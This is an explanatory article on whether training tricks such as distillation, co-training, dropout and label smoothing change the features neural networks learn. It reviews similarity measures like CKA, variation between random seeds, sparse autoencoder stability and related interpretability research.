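# Do accuracy-boosting training tricks change which internal features models learn?

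## What does it mean for two networks to learn the same features?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing numbers through a series of simple stages. Its rules come from training rather than from a programmer. An algorithm shows the network many examples, measures the error of its answers with a formula called the loss, and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss.

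Engineers usually add to this plain procedure to raise accuracy on new data. They may use a second network that trains alongside the first, an older network whose answers the new one imitates, labels that read "90 per cent dog" instead of "dog", random noise, or a penalty on large weights. They judge these additions by the test score, which doesn't measure whether the network's internals change. Such changes matter for interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a network reaches its answers, because researchers often study one trained model in detail. If a modest change in training produces different internals, their findings may hold for that model and few others.

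Suppose two image classifiers have the same architecture and training photographs, but one is trained normally and the other is also trained to imitate a teacher model. Both label 94 per cent of the test photographs correctly. They may detect the same edges, fur textures and wheels, or imitating the teacher may have led the second network to reach the same accuracy using different features. Determining which is true requires a definition of "the same features". There are at least three, and a measure that works for one can be badly misleading about another.

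### Features, layers and runs

A network consists of *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list. Each number in the new list comes from one *neuron* and is called that neuron's *activation* for the given input. A layer's *representation* of a set of inputs is the table of its activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. The last layer of a classifier produces *logits*, one raw score per possible answer, and a fixed formula turns these into probabilities.

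A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents, for instance that an image contains a curve or that a noun is plural. Researchers define the term differently. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) treats a feature as the value of some task-relevant function of the input, which a network may represent strongly or weakly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the properties that neurons have been found to respond to, and warns against settling on a definition too early. It treats a feature as a *direction* in the space of activations, meaning a fixed mixture of neurons. The more strongly the feature is present, the further the activations move along that direction.

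A *training recipe* is everything engineers choose about training except the random seed: data, loss, optimizer, regularization, teacher, and schedule. The seed determines the random elements, such as the starting weights. A *run* is one training of a model from one seed. Two runs of the same recipe already differ internally, so researchers have to distinguish the effect of a recipe from this variation between runs.

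A layer can hold more features than it has neurons, an arrangement known as *superposition*, so pairing up the neurons of two networks may not match up their features. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks that had to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. With five features and two dimensions, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three when the features were usually active. It stored extra features along overlapping directions when each feature was active only rarely. An active feature then also registers weakly as the features it overlaps with, but this causes little error if overlapping features are seldom active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

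Superposition would explain *polysemantic neurons*, which respond to several unrelated features. Where such neurons are common, individual neurons don't correspond well to individual features, and two networks could represent the same features but distribute them differently across their neurons.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small extra network used to separate the mixture. Researchers train it on the activations of the model under study to reconstruct each pattern of activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Each item is a candidate feature, but the model itself may not use it.

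A *circuit* is the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a given task. In an image classifier, it might consist of a wheel detector, a window detector and the weights that combine the two into a car detector. Two networks could both have all three detectors but connect them differently.

### Same outputs, same geometry, same mechanism

Two networks have the same outputs if they give the same answer to every input. They have the same geometry if their layers arrange the inputs in the same way, so that two photographs close together in one network are also close together in the other. They have the same mechanism if they reach their answers through the same features and steps.

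Two networks can produce identical outputs even when the geometry of their internal representations differs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) describe a simple example in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by the inverse leaves the output unchanged, but it can change the distances between inputs inside the layer by any amount.

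Outputs also don't determine the mechanism that produces them. For example, the exclusive-or of two statements is true when exactly one of them is true. A network can compute it as "at least one, and not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Lampinen and colleagues point out that the two methods use different intermediate features and produce different patterns of activation, though no test of the answers could tell them apart.

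Two networks can have representations with the same geometry and still use different mechanisms. Suppose that in a set of test photographs every cow stands on grass and no other animal does. A neuron for cow shapes in one network and a neuron for grass in the other then produce the same activations on the whole set, so any comparison of those activations shows a perfect match. A photograph of a cow on a beach would activate only the cow neuron. Similarity between representations always depends on the inputs used to measure it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in homomorphic encryption, a method for calculating on data that stay encrypted throughout, where the visible pattern of activity has almost no relation to the computation behind it.

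### Instruments for each sense

The simplest way to compare two models' outputs, beyond comparing their accuracy, is *error inconsistency*, the share of test examples that exactly one of them gets right. For two classifiers that are each 90 per cent accurate, it is 0 if they make all their mistakes on the same images, 18 per cent if their mistakes are statistically independent, and 20 per cent if they never get the same image wrong. If both are 99 per cent accurate, it cannot exceed 2 per cent, so the figure is hard to interpret without the accuracies. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), describes a related measure, disagreement, which counts the inputs that the two models label differently. Disagreement also depends on accuracy, and the survey recommends measures that correct for error rates and chance agreement.

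A *linear probe* tests whether a particular feature is present in a layer. Researchers freeze the network, record the layer's activations, and train a linear classifier to predict a property of the input from them, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. High accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract the information, but not that the network learned to represent it. In one experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, a probe could decode a simple feature from an untrained network with at least 98 per cent accuracy. Low accuracy doesn't show that the information is absent, because early layers often hold information that only later layers turn into linear form.

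*Model stitching* tests whether one network can use another's representation. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) take the lower layers of network B and the upper layers of network A, freeze both, and train a thin connecting layer between them. The stitching penalty is the error of this hybrid minus the error of network A. If the penalty is near zero, A's upper layers work about as well with B's representation as with A's own. The connecting layer has to be simple, usually linear, or it could learn the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network into a trained one, and the penalty was high, especially when the networks were joined at a late layer.

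Stitching measures similarity by how much accuracy is lost, and the result can depend on direction. B's representation may work well with A's upper layers even if A's works badly with B's. Stitching is also insensitive to unused information. If someone appended a thousand random numbers to a representation, the connecting layer could discard them. A small loss of accuracy therefore doesn't prove that A and B learned the same features. B may have many features that A lacks, or lack features that A's upper layers never used, and the hybrid will still work.

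*Ablation* comes closest to showing how a network works. The experimenter disables a component, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and measures how far performance falls. This shows what the network depends on, whereas a probe shows only what information someone could read from a layer. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues call activity a representation only if an observer can reliably decode the information from it and intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way. A small drop in performance doesn't prove that the component is unused, since another component may carry the same information.

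### Centered kernel alignment

For geometry, one number has become the habitual choice: *centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues brought to the comparison of neural networks. The experimenter feeds the same inputs to two networks, records one layer from each as the tables X and Y, and centers them by subtracting from each column its average. In its linear form, by far the most common, the score is

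CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of a matrix. The numerator takes the dot product of every neuron in one layer with every neuron in the other, squares these and adds them up. The denominator brings the result into the range from 0 to 1. The same numerator comes out if one tabulates, for each network, how similar it makes every pair of inputs, and then compares the two tables. The layers therefore need neither equal width nor matching neurons.

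Rotating a representation or scaling all of it equally leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching it more in some directions than in others changes CKA. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property deliberately. They proved that a measure unaffected by any invertible linear transformation can't distinguish between full-rank representations when the layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. They also argued that scale is informative, because separate training runs tend to develop similar high-variance directions.

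A small example shows what this choice costs. Take four inputs and three features, each either +1 or −1:

- a = (1, 1, −1, −1)
- b = (1, −1, 1, −1)
- c = (1, −1, −1, 1)

Suppose the activation vectors a, b and c each average to zero, the dot product of any two different ones is 0, and the dot product of each with itself is 4. One network has a layer of two neurons, X = [a, b], and another has Y = [a, c]. The only nonzero entry in YᵀX is 4, so the numerator of linear CKA, the squared norm of that matrix, is 16. XᵀX and YᵀY each have 4 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each has norm √32 and the denominator is 32. The score is therefore 0.5, which is sensible because the networks share one of their two features.

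If both networks instead represent feature a three times as strongly, the dot product of 3a with itself is 36, the numerator is 36² = 1296, and each norm in the denominator is √(36² + 4²) = √1312. The score is 1296/1312, about 0.99, even though half the features still differ completely. Neither a linear probe nor a linear stitching layer can recover b on all four inputs from the network that holds a and c.

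CKA can just as easily understate similarity. If one network represents [a, b] and another represents [3a, b], their features are identical, and the next layer could cancel the factor of 3 by dividing one weight. Yet their CKA is only about 0.78, which is lower than the score it can give two networks that share only half their features.

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) derives the general rule behind the example. Replacing one principal component of a representation (one of its independent directions, ranked by variance) with noise of equal variance lowers CKA roughly in proportion to the square of that component's variance. Normalized Bures similarity, a related measure that sums the singular values of the matrices where CKA sums their squares, falls in proportion to the variance itself. The two measures compare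 as follows on the toy networks.

| First network | Second network | Shared features | CKA | Normalized Bures similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [a, b] | [a, c] | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| [3a, b] | [3a, c] | 1 of 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| [a, b] | [3a, b] | 2 of 2 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The Bures score is less extreme, but it still cannot distinguish the last two cases. Duplicating a feature can mislead CKA just as amplifying it can, because nine neurons that each carry a have the same effect on CKA as one neuron that carries 3a. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that unequal scaling, duplicated features and redundant features can all lower linear CKA even when two representations match exactly by the paper's own definition.

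### How far real networks resemble the example

This matters because the features in a trained network can differ substantially in variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained a small network to report two unrelated properties of a string of binary digits. The easy one was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and both fed into the output in the same way. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 per cent. Part of the gap came from learning order, since it narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first, though the easy one still accounted for more variance. Part came from the many non-equivalent ways to compute a hard feature, which spread its variance over more directions. The imbalance generally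 persisted with dropout and weight decay, two of the training tricks in question.

Using representational similarity analysis, a neuroscience method that also compares tables of pairwise similarity, Lampinen and colleagues found that a network with both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to one with only the easy feature. Networks trained only on hard tasks could look less like each other than like networks trained on easy tasks, even though the hard-task networks all computed the same functions.

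Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured the blind spot using BERT, a language model. They deleted principal components from its last layer, smallest first, until the measured change exceeded the usual distance between two runs with different seeds. With CKA, this took 97 per cent of the components. By then the accuracy of a linear probe for sentiment had fallen from 80 per cent to 63, where guessing would score 50. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation onto the other and measures the remaining gap, reached the threshold at about 85 per cent of components, when probe accuracy was 70 per cent. A weighted form of canonical correlation analysis reached it at about 55 per cent, but it was too sensitive to seeds. It placed the seventh layers of two runs further apart than the seventh layer was from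 any other layer of its own network.

*Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) reports a similar threshold for CKA, 99 per cent, in an image classifier. By contrast, *Geometric Stability* (2026) removed only the largest component from synthetic data, and linear CKA fell from 1.0 to 0.27.

Cloos and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. On one set of recordings, CKA came close to its maximum even though a decoder still extracted less information about the monkey's task from the adjusted noise than from the real neurons. They found no universal threshold for a "good" score because the threshold varied with both the measure and the dataset.

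CKA can also drop for reasons unrelated to function. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved that moving a subset of a representation's points far enough in one direction can drive CKA down to a low limit, and that a single outlier among tens of thousands of points is enough. When they shifted part of an image classifier's representation in a direction that crossed no class boundary, CKA fell to nearly 0, though one linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90 per cent accuracy. They also retrained a network to keep its outputs while giving the CKA scores they chose between its layers. Making all the layers look alike lowered accuracy only from 85.9 to 85.5 per cent. They grant that many applications may never encounter such deliberate manipulations. But even without manipulation, the early layers of a properly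 trained network scored high against those of a network that had memorized random labels and one that had never been trained, although the filters in those layers looked drastically different.

Using too few inputs can also inflate the standard estimate of CKA, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence of spurious similarity that depends on the ratio of features to samples. A common correction removes the bias from the quantities in the CKA formula, but it cannot remove the bias from their ratio, because CKA has no unbiased estimator. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues show this in *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) and propose a distance that does have one.

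Whether another measure would work better than CKA depends on the application. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald et al., 2025) compared 24 similarity measures on six tests, using 14 architectures and seven datasets, and found none that did well in every setting. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Jaccard similarity, which checks whether each input keeps the same nearest neighbours, ranked first for vision models.

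One of the six tests directly concerns training recipes. It checks whether a measure rates models trained with the same amount of data augmentation (random alterations of the training inputs) as more alike than models trained with different amounts. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, CKA reached 0.90 for ResNet-18, an image classifier, and 0.61 for BERT. So CKA can detect a change of recipe, more reliably in some networks than in others, but the score is little help in identifying which features changed. A CKA similarity score of 0.9 between a plain network and one trained with a teacher could reflect a rescaled common feature, a missing rare one, or just the variation between seeds. Interpreting that score requires at least the score for two plain runs on the same inputs, along with a probe, stitch or ablation that targets the relevant features.

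## How much do features differ between runs and between recipes?

Two runs of the same recipe already differ internally, so a training trick counts as changing features only if its effect is larger than that of a new seed. Testing this requires several runs with the trick and several without it, compared both within each recipe and between the two. If pairs from different recipes are less alike than pairs within either recipe, the trick has shifted what the networks represent. If the runs with the trick are only more alike among themselves than the runs without it, the trick has made training more predictable, which can happen without any shift. Most research on seeds covers only runs without the trick, but it provides the baseline for judging the trick's effect.

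### A shared core and some features that appear only once

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and reached accuracies between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. Li and colleagues recorded every neuron's activations on the validation images, correlated each neuron in one network with every neuron in the same layer of another, and looked for the best pairings.

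Many neurons had a nearly perfect counterpart in the other network, but others had none. In the first of the five convolutional layers, 17 per cent of neurons had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. The figure was 37 per cent in the second layer, 63 in the third, 92 in the fourth and 75 in the fifth. Matching neurons by mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear relationships, gave much the same pairs.

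Two networks can share a feature even when their neurons don't match one to one. If one network uses six neurons to cover the variety of human faces and another uses five, strict pairing matches the sixth with an unrelated neuron. To allow for this, Li, Yosinski and colleagues predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, 4.7 neurons could predict one neuron fairly well in the first layer, and 2.5 could in the second. Small groups of neurons therefore span the same subspace in both networks but divide it along different axes. In the three deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and it remained unclear whether the features differed or the fitting had failed. The 92 per cent is thus better read as a limit on how well neurons match than as a count of unshared features.

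The paper's list of future work includes whether dropout and other regularization make separate runs more or less alike.

### Language models trained from different seeds

In language models, individual neurons match even less often. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five runs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For each neuron in one run, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations. They then subtracted a baseline, computed by repeating the search after randomly rotating the other runs' layers. Rotation keeps the information in a layer but mixes its neurons together, so the difference measures how much the match depends on individual neurons.

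Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if this excess correlation was above 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed (about 1.3 per cent), and in the small version about 4 per cent did. They concede that the threshold is arbitrary, but the neurons that passed were often easy to interpret. Some responded to words beginning with a particular letter, some to a comma in the previous token, and some to medical text. They chose to vary the seed because they assumed it was the smallest change one can make to training, and would therefore give a rough bound on the similarity to expect after larger changes.

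*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five GPT-2 runs through training and found that universal neurons appear early and that over 80 per cent of them are still universal at the next stage examined. These few neurons seem to matter, since ablating them raised the loss significantly.

Other measures show more agreement between runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed set both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches. Runs of the same size usually had similar accuracy but agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect, settled at about 0.5. Linear probes for seven properties, including parts of speech, named entities and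 sentiment, nevertheless gave similar results across seeds.

So two runs can share about 1 per cent of their neurons, agree moderately in their answers, and hold much the same linguistic information. These results are compatible because a probe can read a feature from any mixture of neurons. But the size of the seed effect depends heavily on how it is measured, and a trick has to be compared with a baseline measured in the same way.

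Comparing a single pair of runs is also risky. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers in accuracy, and both had loss spikes during training. Anyone who used one of them as the model trained without the trick would have mistakenly attributed the difference to the trick.

### Sparse autoencoders have seeds of their own

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are used to find directions instead of neurons, but they also start from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model fixed and changed only the SAE's seed. Each item in an SAE's dictionary has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it contributes to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted an item as shared if both its directions matched the same item in the other SAE with a cosine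 similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means that two directions coincide, 0 that they are perpendicular).

For a layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia, two SAEs with about 32,000 items each shared 42 per cent of their items. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, SAEs with 131,000 items shared 30 per cent. Across nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the items in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched items had clear explanations, so an item can be interpretable without being reproducible. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. An older type of SAE was more stable than the newer TopK type, which keeps only a fixed number of items active at once.

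In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated the probability that each feature would have a similar counterpart in an SAE trained with a new seed. The average was about 0.75. This is much higher than the earlier figure of 42 per cent, but they used a looser criterion, comparing only decoder directions, and their dictionaries were half the size.

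Most items were stable, reappearing in nearly every run, while a smaller, unstable group reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples from each group, taking four times as many unstable items because these are active less often. Removing the unstable items still did far less damage to both the reconstruction of activations and the language model's predictions. These items tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. As a group, they filled much the same region of activation space in every run, and that region had fewer dimensions than the one the stable items filled. A decade earlier, Li, Yosinski and colleagues had found the same pattern in image classifiers, where subspaces recurred but the axes within them changed. Much of the apparent difference in features between runs may therefore be a difference in the choice of axes.

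Variation between SAEs makes recipes hard to compare. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on a plain network and one on a distilled network, and finds that 40 per cent of the features match. Two SAEs trained on the same network might match no better. The amount of training data matters as well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In one setup on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the share of strictly matching features was 2 per cent with 5 million tokens and 29 per cent with 50 million. The SAE trained on 5 million tokens already reconstructed activations about as well as the reference, even though the two had almost no features in common.

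SAEs also provide a small, direct example of a training trick that changes features. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights to the training of the SAE, without changing the language model. Among the dictionary items still in use, the share that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But the penalty also left most of the dictionary unused. In the setting they examined most closely, only 1,699 of 16,384 items remained in use. By those figures, the number of recurring items rose from fewer than 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller gain than the percentages suggest. They suspect that a smaller dictionary trained without the penalty would learn largely similar features, but they didn't test this.

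### From a new seed to a new dataset

The broadest comparison of seeds with other changes to training is by Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*. They trained or collected 82 ImageNet models and compared them with a fixed base model, a ResNet-50, which is a standard image classifier. They sorted the other models into five groups by how far their training departed from that of the base:

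1. a new seed only;
2. different hyperparameters, meaning settings such as dropout, learning rate and weight decay;
3. a different architecture;
4. a different framework, meaning another training objective on the same data;
5. a different and usually much larger dataset.

The main analysis used only models with 74 to 78 per cent accuracy, so that differences in accuracy would not be mistaken for differences in training. It measured each model's error inconsistency with the base model, which rose on average with each step. The results for individual models are more informative about the effect of tricks, and a selection follows.

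| Second model | Group | Accuracy (%) | Error inconsistency with base (%) | Accuracy of the pair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, new seed | Seed | 76.20 | 8.50 | 77.31 |
| Dropout 0.1 | Hyperparameters | 76.90 | 8.53 | 77.23 |
| Dropout 0.5 | Hyperparameters | 75.03 | 9.65 | 77.06 |
| Weight decay 0.0002 | Hyperparameters | 75.79 | 8.65 | 77.16 |
| Weight decay 0.00001 | Hyperparameters | 74.13 | 10.27 | 76.70 |
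| Label smoothing 0.2 | Hyperparameters | 76.24 | 9.11 | 77.44 |
| Label smoothing 0.5 | Hyperparameters | 75.51 | 10.30 | 77.26 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | Architecture | 74.55 | 14.72 | 78.85 |
| DeiT-Tiny, distilled | Framework | 74.50 | 12.47 | 77.93 |
| SimCLR, trained first without labels | Framework | 75.60 | 12.77 | 78.35 |
| CLIP-S, trained on images with captions | Dataset | 75.67 | 16.87 | 80.42 |
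| ALIGN zero-shot, trained on images with captions | Dataset | 75.50 | 22.95 | 83.42 |

Mild dropout changed the model's errors no more than a new seed did. However, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues list only one model with a new seed, so we can't tell how much its error inconsistency of 8.50 would vary from seed to seed, and a gap of a few hundredths of a point isn't meaningful. Heavier dropout and very weak weight decay clearly exceeded 8.50, but they also lowered accuracy, which tends to raise error inconsistency by itself.

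Among the hyperparameters, label smoothing, which softens the training labels, shows the strongest sign of an effect beyond seed variation. At a strength of 0.2, the model was as accurate as the one trained with a new seed, but its inconsistency was 0.6 points higher. Inconsistency kept rising as the smoothing got stronger, which is hard to attribute to chance differences between seeds. All of these settings still produced less inconsistency than switching to a vision transformer (14.72).

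The framework group, which includes distillation, has only two models in this analysis. The distilled one, DeiT-Tiny, is also a transformer, so its score of 12.47 combines the effects of the teacher and the architecture, and the study can't isolate how a teacher affects a student's errors. The undistilled ViT-B/16 scored higher than both framework models, so the ranking of the groups holds for their averages but not for every pair of models.

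Even the most distant pair, a ResNet-50 (76.5 per cent accurate) and ALIGN (75.5 per cent), made correlated errors. If their errors were independent, exactly one of the two would be right on about 36 per cent of images. The actual figure was 23 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent for two ResNet-50s with different seeds. Combining the ResNet-50 with ALIGN still raised accuracy to 83.4 per cent, nearly 7 points above the better of the two. Combining two ResNet-50s with different seeds gained about one point.

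Much weaker models helped too, if their training was different enough. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues started with a model that was 82.9 per cent accurate and raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent by adding only models below 78 per cent. The weaker models must therefore have learned something useful that the more accurate one had not. CLIP-S did better on human-made objects and the ResNet-50 on nature, whereas the strengths of two architectures trained on the same data did not divide this way.

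### From errors to features

Errors are only indirect evidence about features. Two networks might represent the same properties of an image but weigh them differently in the last layer, and so fail on different photographs. Networks with different features could also make the same errors, as with the cow detector and the grass detector that respond to the same pictures. In an appendix, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared CKA with agreement in errors for a handful of models and found the two were not well correlated.

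So they also tested the representations directly. They joined a random part of the base model's last representation to a random part of another model's, without exceeding the original number of dimensions, and trained a linear classifier on the result. The mixtures did better than either full representation, and the gain was larger when the two models' training differed more. Each representation must have contained something useful that a linear classifier could not get from the other.

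In a second version of the test, which is more informative about ordinary tricks, they ranked the joined dimensions by a measure of diversity and counted how many the classifier needed to reach 76 per cent accuracy. On average, pairs that differed by a seed needed 2,304 dimensions, pairs with different hyperparameters 2,057, pairs with different architectures 1,392, and pairs with different datasets 512. Changing hyperparameters therefore added only a little more diversity than a new seed did. The difference of 247 dimensions is smaller than the interval of 256 at which they ran the test.

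The pattern also held on Pascal VOC, a benchmark for identifying which of 20 kinds of object appear in a photograph. The best single model scored 90.7 per cent, and the best joined pair scored 91.4. The best combinations did not include the model with the highest ImageNet accuracy. The 0.7-point gain is modest, but it was an improvement over some of the strongest image models of the time.

These results support the claim that a sufficiently different recipe produces different features. They are much weaker evidence that dropout or weight decay at normal strength does so. They also don't show whether tricks change features that have little effect on accuracy, because all these tests score a representation by how well it classifies.

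### Which of two redundant features a network learns

Recipes can matter partly because training data often allow several solutions. If every triangle in a dataset is red, a network can learn to recognize triangles from their shape, their colour, or both. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built such datasets from images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. They could make any two of these properties predict the label equally well.

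When shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly, a linear probe could read colour almost perfectly from the trained network and shape much less well. When shape and texture were the redundant pair, the probe read shape better than texture. In some layers, the less readable feature was even harder to read than it had been before training. In both pairs, the feature that was easier to read after training was also the easier one to read from the untrained network, where the order was colour, then shape, then texture. Two architectures gave the same ranking.

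A network could even rely more on an easy feature than on a more reliable one. In a separate experiment with strings of binary digits, a hard feature, which no weighted sum of the inputs could extract, predicted the label 90 per cent of the time. Even when an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, was right only 80 per cent of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard one and was less accurate as a result.

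If the feature a model relies on depends on what is easy to extract at the start, then two seeds of the same architecture should usually rely on the same feature, and a trick should change that feature only if it changes which one is easier to learn. Changes to the data can do this, but dropout and weight decay don't obviously do so. Hermann and Lampinen cite earlier work in which standard ImageNet classifiers relied on texture more than shape, and data augmentation reduced this reliance. They found the reverse order of preference with their own artificial images. A teacher might also change which feature a student relies on if the teacher's outputs carry information about a feature the student would otherwise neglect. Hermann and Lampinen tested neither teachers nor regularization, so the argument is only a prediction for these.

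Their work also shows that the seed baseline varies with the feature learned, even for one architecture and one measure. Under representational similarity analysis, runs that had learned to classify shape had an average similarity of 0.62, while runs that had learned texture, the harder feature, averaged 0.41. A trick that only shifted a network's reliance from hard features to easy ones could therefore make runs look more consistent, which wouldn't be evidence that the features were better or more objective.

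### Do capable models converge anyway?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes an influential argument that all these differences will shrink. It argues that large models are converging on a shared representation as their performance improves, whatever their training objective and whether they process text or images. One reason it gives is that a model that does only one task can use many different representations, but larger models do more tasks, and eventually they will all do the same ones. If this is right, a training trick might affect how quickly a model approaches the shared representation but not, in the long run, which representation it learns.

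The hypothesis is about trends among capable models, so a low similarity between two small networks doesn't refute it. In *Training objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) found that two models that look alike on one set of images often don't on another, and that the training objective was the most important factor in whether they do. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, carried over between datasets better than similarities among classifiers or among models trained on images with text. Convergence measured on a few popular datasets could therefore partly reflect the choice of datasets. However, this finding is about how stable the similarity scores are, which is different from how high they are.

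In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested two possible causes of similarity between networks, shared training examples and shared tasks. They first trained pairs of networks on the same kinds of data and varied the share of examples that both networks saw. For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, CKA rose from about 0.45 with no shared examples to about 0.57 when all were shared. In another set of runs, they kept the images the same and changed the labels. Each image contained a coloured shape and a digit. CKA was close to 0 when one network had to name the shape and the other the digit, compared with about 0.65 when both had to name the shape, digit and colour.

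So a shared task can make a large difference even with identical images, which fits the reasoning behind the Platonic hypothesis. However, the experiment is confounded because the number of classes grew from about ten to 800 as the overlap increased. In a different setup, where networks shared more or fewer of the CIFAR-100 classes, a larger overlap was associated with lower CKA on CIFAR-100. The models were also small, and the main results rely on CKA, which has known weaknesses. Even with the same examples and the same task, the CIFAR-100 classifiers reached a CKA of only about 0.57, so a similar score between a plain network and one trained with a trick would not be evidence that the trick had changed anything.

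The link between performance and convergence has also come under pressure. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* derives how alike two runs become in a case simple enough to solve exactly. Two linear networks learn the same rule from separate samples with separate noise. Let S be the strength of the signal relative to the noise and α the number of training examples per input dimension. The correlation between what the two networks learn is then

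ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1, and ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1.

More data first makes the networks less alike and then more alike. With S = 1, the correlation is about 0.17 at 0.5 examples per dimension, falls to 0.09 at 1.1, and rises to 0.5 at 2. The correlation is lowest where the network has just enough capacity to fit every training example, including its noise, so each network's solution depends heavily on its own noise. Cleaner data always makes the two networks more alike. The paper finds the same qualitative pattern in nonlinear networks and on real data, and reports that networks with better test performance don't necessarily have more similar representations.

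This evidence suggests that shared data and tasks explain much of the similarity between models, and that accuracy alone is a poor predictor of it. The largest models, which train on vast and overlapping collections of text and images, could still converge. Even models with similar overall geometry could differ in rare or low-variance features.

Some training tricks change the goal of training, while others leave it alone. Dropout and weight decay keep the data, labels and task the same, so most of the factors that seem to make features similar stay fixed. In the ImageNet comparison, their effects were correspondingly small at ordinary strengths. Co-training and distillation train the network to match another network's outputs, so they could more plausibly lead to different features.

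## What happens when two networks are trained together?

In *co-training*, engineers train two or more networks at the same time on the same task, with a loss term that penalizes differences between their outputs. This usually helps, though it isn't obvious why, since all the networks start from random weights. Engineers can then keep just one network, which takes no more computation to run than a network trained alone. Both have the same architecture, so any systematic internal difference between them comes from the training.

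### Matching probabilities and matching logits

The best-known version comes from Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Mutual Learning*. A network A that trains alongside a peer B has the loss

L_A = CE_A + KL(p_B ‖ p_A)

CE_A is the cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which is high when A gives the correct label a low probability. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities that the two networks assign to the possible labels:

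KL(p_B ‖ p_A) = Σ p_B(m) · log( p_B(m) / p_A(m) ), summed over all labels m

The KL term is zero when the two networks' probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. Network B has the same loss with the roles swapped. In a larger group, each network averages its KL terms over all its peers.

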